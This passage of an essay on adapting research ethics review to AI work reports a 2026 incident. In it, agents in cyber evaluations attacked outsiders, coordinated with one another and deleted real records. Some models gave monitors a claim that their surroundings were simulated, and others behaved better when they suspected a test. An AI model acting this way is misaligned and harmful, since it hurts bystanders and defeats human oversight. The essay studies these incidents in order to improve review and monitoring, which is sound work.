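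AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By October 1, it had made enough changes to resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. In its August report, AISI had said that staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It had also promised to check that agents can solve each task in the intended way, because a faulty prompt in some runs had led the agent to believe that there was no solution within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

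The detailed follow-up has come from the organizations involved. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and AISI researchers replayed the incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which METR doesn't appear to have published as of early December.

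### How many test runs reveal a problem

A large enough pilot might have alerted AISI to the problem. Anthropic reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included unsanctioned actions. If each run independently had that chance of including them, the probability of seeing at least one case in *n* runs would be 1 − (34/43)ⁿ. Two runs would have a 37% chance of showing the problem, five a 69% chance, and 13 a 95% chance. So a check of one or two runs would probably have found no unsanctioned actions.

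Rarer behavior takes many more runs to find. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, and at that rate a tester would need about 104 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 combined runs. At 95% confidence, this result rules out only rates above about 7%, because models with a true rate of 6.6% would still have a clean record over 44 runs 5% of the time. Even a rate of one run in 20 is consistent with the result. The calculation also treats the five models as one. If each had about nine runs, the limit for any single model would be about 28%.

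All these figures are more precise than they should be, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. Some of the nine cases may therefore have happened partly because of earlier ones. Agents in a small pilot would have had fewer such traces to find, so 13 runs might not have been enough.

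Running the pilot on the open internet also raises an ethical problem, because it puts at risk the people the pilot is supposed to protect.

### How quickly an approval goes out of date

Ethics committees have traditionally dealt with surprises through *continuing review*, in which they look again at work already under way. American boards do this at least once a year for riskier studies, and Chinese committees normally do it every six or 12 months.

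These intervals are long compared with the pace of AI. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months.

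| Time between reviews | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3.6 months | 2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

If a committee approved a project when the best agents could manage two-hour tasks, then by the first annual review it would be overseeing agents that could manage 20-hour tasks.

That doesn't make the project ten times as dangerous, because METR's measure is based largely on software tasks, and models are weaker at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. But hacking is closer to the kind of work models are good at. AISI reported earlier in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling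 every few months, and that the pace had increased.

More frequent reviews would help, but a project's risks can jump when the team switches to a new model, which might happen the day after a review.

### Approving one stage at a time

The containment levels that a national board might use are a form of *staged approval*, in which reviewers approve one step at a time and specify the evidence they will need before approving the next. A cyber evaluation might begin on a closed network with simulated websites. The agents could then get access to a short list of real sites that they need for downloading tools. They would get access to the open internet only if they had not interfered with outsiders in the earlier stages and staff had shown that they could cut the connection immediately.

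OpenAI has adopted a version of this for training. thezvi quotes the company as saying it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". This could catch a problem before the model is finished, though OpenAI still decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough.

The main weakness of staged approval is that a model may behave differently outside the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and checked whether they attacked people or organizations outside the task. Newer Anthropic models did this much less often than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing whether they behave as their developers intend. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra posed a different problem because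 it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

Bad results in simulation should count for more than good ones. If a model attacks outsiders in a simulation, that is a strong reason not to connect it to the internet, but good behavior in the simulation is only a weak reason to connect it.

The early stages also have to be as isolated as planned. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cyber evaluations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

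A committee that read a plan for those evaluations would have seen an offline test and might have approved it quickly. Someone therefore has to inspect the actual test system before each stage, preferably someone who didn't build it.

### Reviewing again when the model changes

The simulated challenges also show why approval for one model shouldn't carry over to the next. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

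| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

A committee that had approved an evaluation because of GPT-5.5's clean record would have had no basis for extending that approval to GPT-6 Astra. A newer model can also have a better record than its predecessor, so a new review might allow a team to relax its precautions.

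A sensible rule would require a new review whenever a team changes the model, gives it more access, or gets a surprising result from a capability test. It should also require one when another organization reports a serious incident in similar work. Under this rule, AISI's finding about cheating and OpenAI's disclosure would both have triggered a review on July 21.

Somebody has to notice that the rule applies, and the Zurich researchers never told their committee that they had added profiling. AI developers could automate part of this by setting their computing systems to block an approved evaluation from starting on any model that the approval doesn't name.

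That would not catch everything, because a model can become more capable without getting a new name, perhaps through better tools, better prompts or more computing power. A trigger based on test scores has a different problem. Once models can complete the hardest test, their scores on it can't show further improvement. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built.

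Reviewers also test only for problems they have thought of. Anthropic audited its models before release but got no warning of misbehavior this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It now tests for this, but expects that other gaps remain. More frequent reviews wouldn't have helped if they had used the same tests.

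### Stopping rules and data monitoring boards

Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring board, a group of independent experts who examine the results as they accumulate. The board can usually see which patients got which treatment, even when the researchers can't, and it can recommend stopping the trial if one group is doing much worse.

The board normally works with *stopping rules* that the researchers set in advance. These guard against stopping too early as well as too late. Checking the results five times with the usual 5% significance test gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, so the rules require stronger evidence at each check than that test does.

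In 2002, the board of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, recommended stopping a trial of combined hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women. Breast cancer cases had exceeded the limit set for the trial, and the overall risks appeared to exceed the benefits. The trial ended about three years early.

In the test of a warmer chatbot, people outside the product team could watch the dependence scores for both groups and enforce the limit reviewers had set. Reviewers should set that limit before the test starts, because the team will find it harder to be objective after learning that the warm version is popular. The plan should also say how the company will withdraw the warm version without upsetting the people most attached to it.

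For an agent with internet access, the rule can be much simpler and needs no statistical test. Staff should stop every run after the first confirmed action against an outsider. If AISI had run Mythos 5 one attempt at a time and checked each before starting the next, then at a 21% rate it would have stopped at about the fifth run on average. AISI stopped everything quickly once it knew, but the activity had already been going on for three days.

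Stopping rules work less well for rare or slow harms. Suppose a new chatbot personality causes a crisis in one user out of 10,000. A test on 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of producing no crises, but a launch to 100 million would cause about 10,000. Dependence on the chatbot might also take longer to develop than the test lasts.

Companies could keep monitoring a system after launch, but if every user gets the new version at once, a monitoring board has no one to compare them with. A company can keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months. This would cost little and make a gradual harm much easier to detect.

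### Live monitoring and its blind spots

A stopping rule for agents depends on someone noticing the first bad action. No human can read everything that thousands of agents do, so developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and can block a step or alert a person.

When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents it had disclosed, its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behavior. But a different type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the worst case because it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. An ethics committee should therefore ask whether a monitor can detect a harmful action even when the agent gives a plausible excuse for it. A demonstration with staged misbehavior would be better evidence than a description of the software.

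Such a demonstration will not stay valid for long. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. If reviewers approve a project because it has a good monitor, the approval should expire when the team changes the model, even if the monitor stays the same.

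Applicants may offer to tell the agent not to harm anyone. This is worth doing, and AISI hadn't specifically told its agents to avoid manipulating people. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident, they edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still attacked in every attempt. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 attempts. The instruction helped a great deal, but it still failed 12% of the time, so it can't replace cutting off access.

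The Australian government gives similar advice in *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026. It warns organizations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and tells them to limit agents' permissions and test emergency shutdown procedures. A committee could ask for the date and result of the last shutdown drill, which are much easier to check than a promise of "human oversight".

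### Incident reports

Even careful reviewers will miss some dangers, so they need to hear quickly when something goes wrong. An AI version of the Common Rule's duty to report unanticipated problems would cover near misses and harm to bystanders. Reports would go to the project's own reviewers and to other organizations doing similar work.

AISI published its account only a week after discovering the incident. But OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 did not prevent AISI's incident a few days later. Each organization needs a named person who reads incident reports and has the authority to pause its projects.

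People can report only the incidents they find. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. In August, it discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. METR (2026) wrote in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. That result is encouraging, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to wait for a fuller search.

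Voluntary reporting also makes the most diligent organizations look the most dangerous, because they search harder and find more. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI acknowledges that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and that risks now arise during development. But AISI aims to contribute to shared standards, not to impose requirements on developers. A legal duty to report would be fairer if it also required developers to search their records, since otherwise a company could comply without looking for anything to report.

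The first explanation of an incident may also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about their beliefs. Reviewers need to know which explanation is right, because fixing the internet connection would be enough for a configuration mistake but not for a reckless model. A reporting rule should therefore require the basic facts within days and a fuller explanation a few months later. Reviewers should keep any emergency restrictions in place until they have read the fuller explanation.

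## Keeping review proportionate

A rule might send a project back to its reviewers at every stage, at every change of model and after every serious incident elsewhere. Each requirement is easy to defend on its own, but together they could overwhelm a committee. University and hospital boards have struggled with this problem for decades, and their record shows how an AI scheme could go wrong.

### Ethics creep

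Kevin Haggerty, a University of Alberta sociologist who sat on a research ethics board, named the problem in *Ethics Creep* (2004). The paper describes how ethics rules in Canada were spreading to new activities and institutions while also getting stricter for the activities they already covered. It compares academics with journalists, who can gather the same knowledge under quite different rules. Haggerty thought one result of this expansion was a break between following the rules and acting ethically.

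*Creeping Ethical Regulation and the Strangling of Research* gives a British example of rules getting stricter. Researchers could previously skip committee review if their project raised no significant ethical issues. A revised framework exempted only research that relied entirely on data already in the public domain.

Growth in ethics review becomes creep when the extra work brings no matching gain in protection. Not all growth is a fault, and there are good reasons to review chatbot experiments that no committee now sees.

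Boards have strong incentives to let this happen. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their board, recounts that the US health department suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities between 1998 and 2002. Inspectors focused mostly on small procedural lapses, so universities hired compliance staff to perfect the paperwork. A board can also expect blame for a study that hurts someone, but rarely for delaying a useful one. Reviewers at an AI company would feel the same pressure after a public scandal.

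### Delay, cost and disagreement

The best evidence on inconsistency comes from studies that sent one plan to many boards. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, tracked the approval of an observational brain injury study at 66 hospitals in 18 countries. No board rejected the study, and the median time from submission to final approval was 114 days. The fastest approvals, in Serbia and Romania, took one day, and the slowest, in the UK, took 535 days. Fourteen countries classed the study as observational, while France and Hungary classed it as interventional.

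*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports a similar spread for two other study plans. Researchers got 34 decisions, which took between 0 and 130 days, and no board objected to either plan.

Boards also disagree about how much review a project needs. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a quality improvement study that went to 14 boards. Twelve used expedited review and two held a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites had to document participants' consent.

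The boards in that study took 14 days on average to approve it, but the local researchers took 45 days to submit it. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the rules may explain the slow submission. Timing only the committee's review would therefore miss most of this delay.

The financial cost of review is harder to find out. According to the Institute for Progress, American universities usually pay for their boards out of the general overhead on grants, so researchers never see a price. The institute describes one rare-disease study that used only stored samples and took two and a half years to approve. It took six months just to get a first draft of the application from a writer employed by the university. An independent board later estimated that it could have handled the study in about seven days for $1,105. This is one case chosen by people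 campaigning for reform, so it doesn't show how common such delays are.

In *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, Pearce (2026) argues that slow approval of medical trials causes more deaths than ethics boards prevent. Min-Fu Tsan, one of the commentators, had objected that Pearce offered no data showing that boards delay trials. Pearce replied with several studies, including a pilot that cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. The pilot is good evidence that much of the delay was avoidable, but it doesn't show how many people died because of the delay.

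That argument applies to only some AI work. Delaying a new chatbot personality by a month costs a company some money, but the same delay to a tool that detects sepsis, or to a test that would have found a dangerous flaw, could do much more harm.

### What nobody has measured

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) covers 198 empirical studies of ethics review, none of which was a controlled trial, randomized or otherwise. About three-quarters of the studies examined administrative processes. Only seven studied the research participants whom ethics review is supposed to protect.

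Their search ended in 2014, but *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, found that the agencies overseeing about 2,300 American boards had still never assessed how well review protects people. The agencies also inspected few boards. OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133. By June 2024 the agencies had formed a working group on measuring effectiveness, but GAO listed its recommendation as only partly addressed.

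*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarizes a study by Lidz and colleagues, who observed review boards conduct 104 reviews at ten large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Half of the reviews didn't compare risks with benefits, and 21% of the reviews of riskier studies didn't discuss ways to reduce the risk. Consent forms may get so much attention because they are easy to edit.

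Defenders of ethics boards can reply that these studies miss the main benefits. A researcher who knows that a committee will read the plan may drop a reckless idea before writing it down, or improve the design while filling in the form. Neither change appears in the board's records. Stanford's toxicity team, for example, noticed the risk of misuse before any panelist had read its statement. A board that never rejects anything may be useless, or its standards may be so well known that nobody submits a bad plan. The approvals that Timmers and colleagues counted fit either explanation.

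The reply is fair, but it doesn't justify any particular amount of review. Researchers who give up on a valuable study because of the paperwork are just as invisible as those who give up on a harmful one. Deterrence probably depends on researchers knowing that a competent person will read their plan, so a fourth round of edits to the consent form is unlikely to deter much more.

### Reforms that reduced the work

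The 2018 revision of the Common Rule widened the exemptions for low-risk research. It also ended automatic yearly review for most studies that qualify for the one-member procedure or have only data analysis left. A board can still review such a study again, but it must record why. This is a clever change because the board must now justify extra work that used to happen by default.

An exemption helps only if researchers can use it easily. The rare-disease study that took two and a half years would normally have qualified for an exemption or a quick review.

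Another reform replaced separate reviews at each site with a single review covering all sites. Since 2018 the NIH has required this for the multisite studies it funds. In an early test with a flu vaccine trial, sites that relied on a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 at the others, according to the Institute for Progress. But those sites also reported higher initial costs and more administrative work, and some still did parts of their own review. Pearce cites later research by Green and colleagues, which found that the requirement had often "shifted or even increased burden rather than reduced it".

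The European brain injury study suggests that duplicated review affects approval time more than centralization does. Approval took a median of 98 days where one central board decided for the whole country, and 189 days where each hospital repeated a full review after the central one. Local boards acting alone were fastest, at 50 days. The comparison is rough because the countries have different laws. An AI project could easily face a company board, a funder's panel and a conference's ethics reviewers in turn, and it would be sensible for each later reviewer to accept the earlier findings unless the project had changed.

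Britain has a lighter route called proportionate review for health studies that raise no material ethical issues. A subcommittee considers them by email or online instead of at a full meeting. The Health Research Authority's *Proportionate Review* counts 1,191 of these reviews in 2025, up from a low of 831 in 2022. The 2025 total was about 30% of the 3,990 studies that received a final opinion, according to the authority's *Research Ethics Committee review*.

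Proportionate review saved a modest amount of time. It took a median of 20 days in 2025, compared with 28 or 29 days across all studies, depending on who sponsored them, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025*. The bigger saving may be in committee members' time.

Many applicants wrongly chose the lighter review route and lost time when their studies had to move to a full committee. The Health Research Authority therefore published a questionnaire that helps applicants check whether they qualify and takes no more than five minutes (*Proportionate Review toolkit*).

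Some delays can be fixed without new rules. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* describes a committee that took a median of 53 days to review large commercial drug trials, significantly longer than its sister committees. It was repeating a scientific review of plans that the FDA had already examined and that nobody could change. Managers trained the slowest chairs and showed them their own figures, and the committee's review times then matched those of the other committees.

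### A hypothetical screen for 10,000 projects

Much depends on the first, quick look at a project. Suppose an AI company or regulator receives 10,000 projects a year, and 100 (1%) of them are seriously risky. A full review takes five hours. A short screening form catches 90% of the risky projects and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

The screen sends 90 risky projects and 495 harmless ones (5% of 9,900) to reviewers, 585 in all. Reviewing these takes 2,925 hours, compared with 50,000 for all projects. However, ten risky projects go ahead without review.

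Suppose instead that cautious staff add questions to the form after each scandal until it wrongly flags 20% of harmless projects, without catching any more of the risky ones. The other assumptions stay the same.

| Approach | Projects reviewed | Hours of review | Risky projects missed | Risky projects found per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Screen that wrongly flags 5% | 585 | 2,925 | 10 | 3.1 |
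| Screen that wrongly flags 20% | 2,070 | 10,350 | 10 | 0.9 |

The first row is based on the generous assumption that a full review never misses anything. In the last row, the work more than triples without making anyone safer, which is an example of ethics creep. Tired reviewers might also do worse, because fewer than one in 20 of the projects they read would be risky.

The length of the form matters as much as the length of the meeting, but the table leaves out the time applicants spend filling in the form. At five minutes each, 10,000 forms take about 830 hours. At half an hour each, they take 5,000 hours, which is more than the reviews themselves take.

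Whether missing ten projects is acceptable depends on how much harm they could do. Finding them by reviewing the other 9,415 projects would take about 47,000 hours, or 4,700 hours for each missed project. That much work isn't justified to prevent ten badly worded surveys, but it could be if one of the ten might help somebody start a pandemic. The decision to review the most dangerous kinds of project, such as frontier training runs and the release of powerful model weights, shouldn't depend on a screening form. These projects are few and easy to recognize, so a rule can require review for all of them.

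### Limits to write into the rules

The calculation favors narrow review triggers. A trigger such as "uses AI to influence people" would flag most of the software industry, while "an agent with hacking tools and live internet access" would flag a handful of teams. If a narrow trigger misses a case, the designers can add another to cover it.

For everything else, teams could certify for themselves that no trigger applies, with somebody outside the team checking a sample. Random audits are much better at keeping people honest than at finding rare dangers. In the hypothetical, auditing a random 2% of the unflagged projects would mean reading about 188 of them, and would find one of the ten missed projects about once every five years. But if one team in ten had given a false answer on the form, the same audit would find about 19 of the false answers. Auditors who want to find dangers should choose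 projects that resemble past incidents.

Reviewers also need a deadline, and the rules should say what happens if they miss it. Tight deadlines are achievable. In its performance report, the Health Research Authority says it gave a final ethics opinion on every drug trial in England within 60 days for the second year running. For a low-risk AI project, silence could count as approval, as it generally does for real-world tests under the EU's AI Act. That default would be dangerous for a weight release, because a company could win approval by sending the committee more documents than it can review in time. If the committee misses the deadline in such a case, the decision should go to a named senior person and the project should stay on hold.

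Publishing decisions would make reviewers more consistent, because applicants could point to how reviewers treated a similar project. Britain publishes summaries of all new studies that its health service committees approve, typically within 90 days (NIHR's *Clinical Trials Toolkit Routemap*). An AI company could delay publication until the product is released, or omit technical details, and still explain the reviewers' concerns and requirements.

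An appeal should go to people who didn't make the first decision. The Institute for Progress complains that American boards have no formal appeals process, and that most of the researchers it interviewed would criticize their own board only anonymously. Appeals also provide evidence about the review criteria, which are probably too vague if a second panel often reverses the first.

Each trigger could also have a sunset clause and lapse after perhaps two years unless somebody makes the case for keeping it. Rules about AI become outdated quickly, and a compute threshold that once covered only a few frontier models may later cover ordinary ones. But when the danger is rare, finding no dangerous projects is weak evidence that a trigger is unnecessary. If a trigger flags 400 projects and none proves dangerous, the true rate of dangerous projects could still be as high as about 0.75%. That may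 be too high for a catastrophic risk, so its trigger should lapse only if experts conclude that the danger has decreased.

Making that case requires measuring what review achieves. A reasonable measure is the number of serious risks that reviewers found and the team then reduced, divided by the total hours spent on review, including the applicants' hours. People outside the committee should judge which risks were serious, because reviewers will otherwise count corrections to consent forms as serious risks.

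A committee could score well on this measure alone by reading only the most obviously dangerous projects, so the measure should be paired with one for what the committee misses. GAO suggests testing boards with mock protocols, which are invented applications. An AI company could slip a few into the queue each year, some with a hidden danger and some harmless, and count how many of each its screen flags. It could also randomly assign borderline projects to a quick or a full review and compare the finished designs, which would be the kind of controlled trial that Nicholls and colleagues couldn't find.

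### Language models as aids to reviewers

Language models could reduce the work of ethics review, and people have proposed using them at two points in the process. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes using one to help the review board. The model would be trained on the board's own past decisions and have access to local rules. It would check applications for missing documents and contradictions, and find similar earlier cases, which most boards have no searchable record of. Humans would still make the difficult judgments and the final decision.

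*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a prototype that helps applicants, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A social scientist pastes in a research proposal and gets a report in 30 to 60 seconds, with a risk score from 1 to 5 and suggestions for reducing the problems. Researchers in the study by Patel and colleagues spent three times as long preparing their applications as the boards spent approving them, so it may be better to save time on preparation than on approval.

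Grohmann warns that a model trained on a committee's past decisions could copy its prejudices, such as a bias against interviews and other qualitative methods. A model may also assess the same proposal differently on different occasions, though human reviewers do this too.

The published evidence is limited. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an early test of four models on seven case studies. Every model noticed several ethical issues, but there were key omissions. Today's models are much more capable, so those omissions are weak evidence of what current models would miss. Seven cases are also too few to judge any model, and mock applications would be a better test.

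A model could read the full plans of the 9,415 projects that the screening form didn't flag. If it found five of the ten risky projects and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, human reviewers would have 99 more projects to read, which would take 495 hours. That is about 99 hours for each risky project found, compared with 4,700 if humans read everything.

A model is more useful for adding projects to human review than for removing them from it. A false alarm takes five hours to review, while a false clearance could let a dangerous project proceed without human review. Meta's plan to let software approve most product changes was an example of the riskier use.

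Both papers raise the danger that reviewers may stop thinking hard once a model has given its opinion. One remedy is for reviewers to write down their own concerns before they see the model's. Applicants can also use a model to polish a plan until it passes, without making the project any safer. An AI company that reviews its projects with its own model is relying on a system it trained, while using a competitor's model could mean sending its secrets to that competitor. An open-weight model running on the reviewers' own computers would avoid both problems.

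### Safety research and work that moves elsewhere

Review could do the most damage by slowing down safety research. Safety researchers switch off models' filters and measure their weapons skills, which would meet several of the likely triggers for review. The median wait in the brain injury study was 114 days, slightly longer than the estimated 110 days between major AI model releases, so a safety test that waited that long might start after the next model was released.

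Exempting safety research altogether would be a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluation in July 2026 was safety research, and its agents still tried to manipulate strangers. A faster review process would be better, like the one the Health Research Authority (2026) describes for urgent medical trials. Oxford researchers applied on June 24 to test an Ebola vaccine, a committee reviewed the trial five days later, and the researchers had a final opinion by July 13.

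AI reviewers could speed up routine tests further by approving a whole family of them in advance. A team might get standing permission to run any hacking test on a closed network that an outsider has inspected. The team would log each test and return to the committee only for something the permission didn't cover, such as connecting an agent to the internet or using a new model.

Strict review can also push work to places that have none. Haggerty's comparison with journalism shows how easily the same activity can fall outside the rules when it is called something else. An AI researcher could leave a university for a company or run an experiment as a hobby. A company could move a project to a country with weaker rules.

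Review work can also move to independent boards, which charge fees and belong to no university or hospital. They reviewed 25% of investigational drug research in the United States in 2012 and 48% in 2021. The Institute for Progress welcomes this, arguing that these boards are faster and freer from university politics. But they depend on customers who can choose another board, and regulators have paid them little attention. The FDA found that independent boards handled about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it inspected in 2023 and 2024. It now plans to inspect each of them at least every five years.

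None of this shows that independent boards are more lenient. But if AI companies could choose their reviewers, a regulator would need to inspect the busiest boards most often. Britain already audits its ethics committees. The Health Research Authority's *HRA and Devolved Administrations Accreditation Scheme Report* (2026) records 21 audits between April and September, and at least one committee was accredited only with conditions.

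Nobody knows how much AI work would move to avoid review. A wait of several months might drive some teams abroad, though a five-minute form is unlikely to. Reviewers could find out by recording every withdrawn application and checking whether the project reappears elsewhere. The sponsor of the lung cancer test in the Veterans Affairs pilot tried to move its project in this way.
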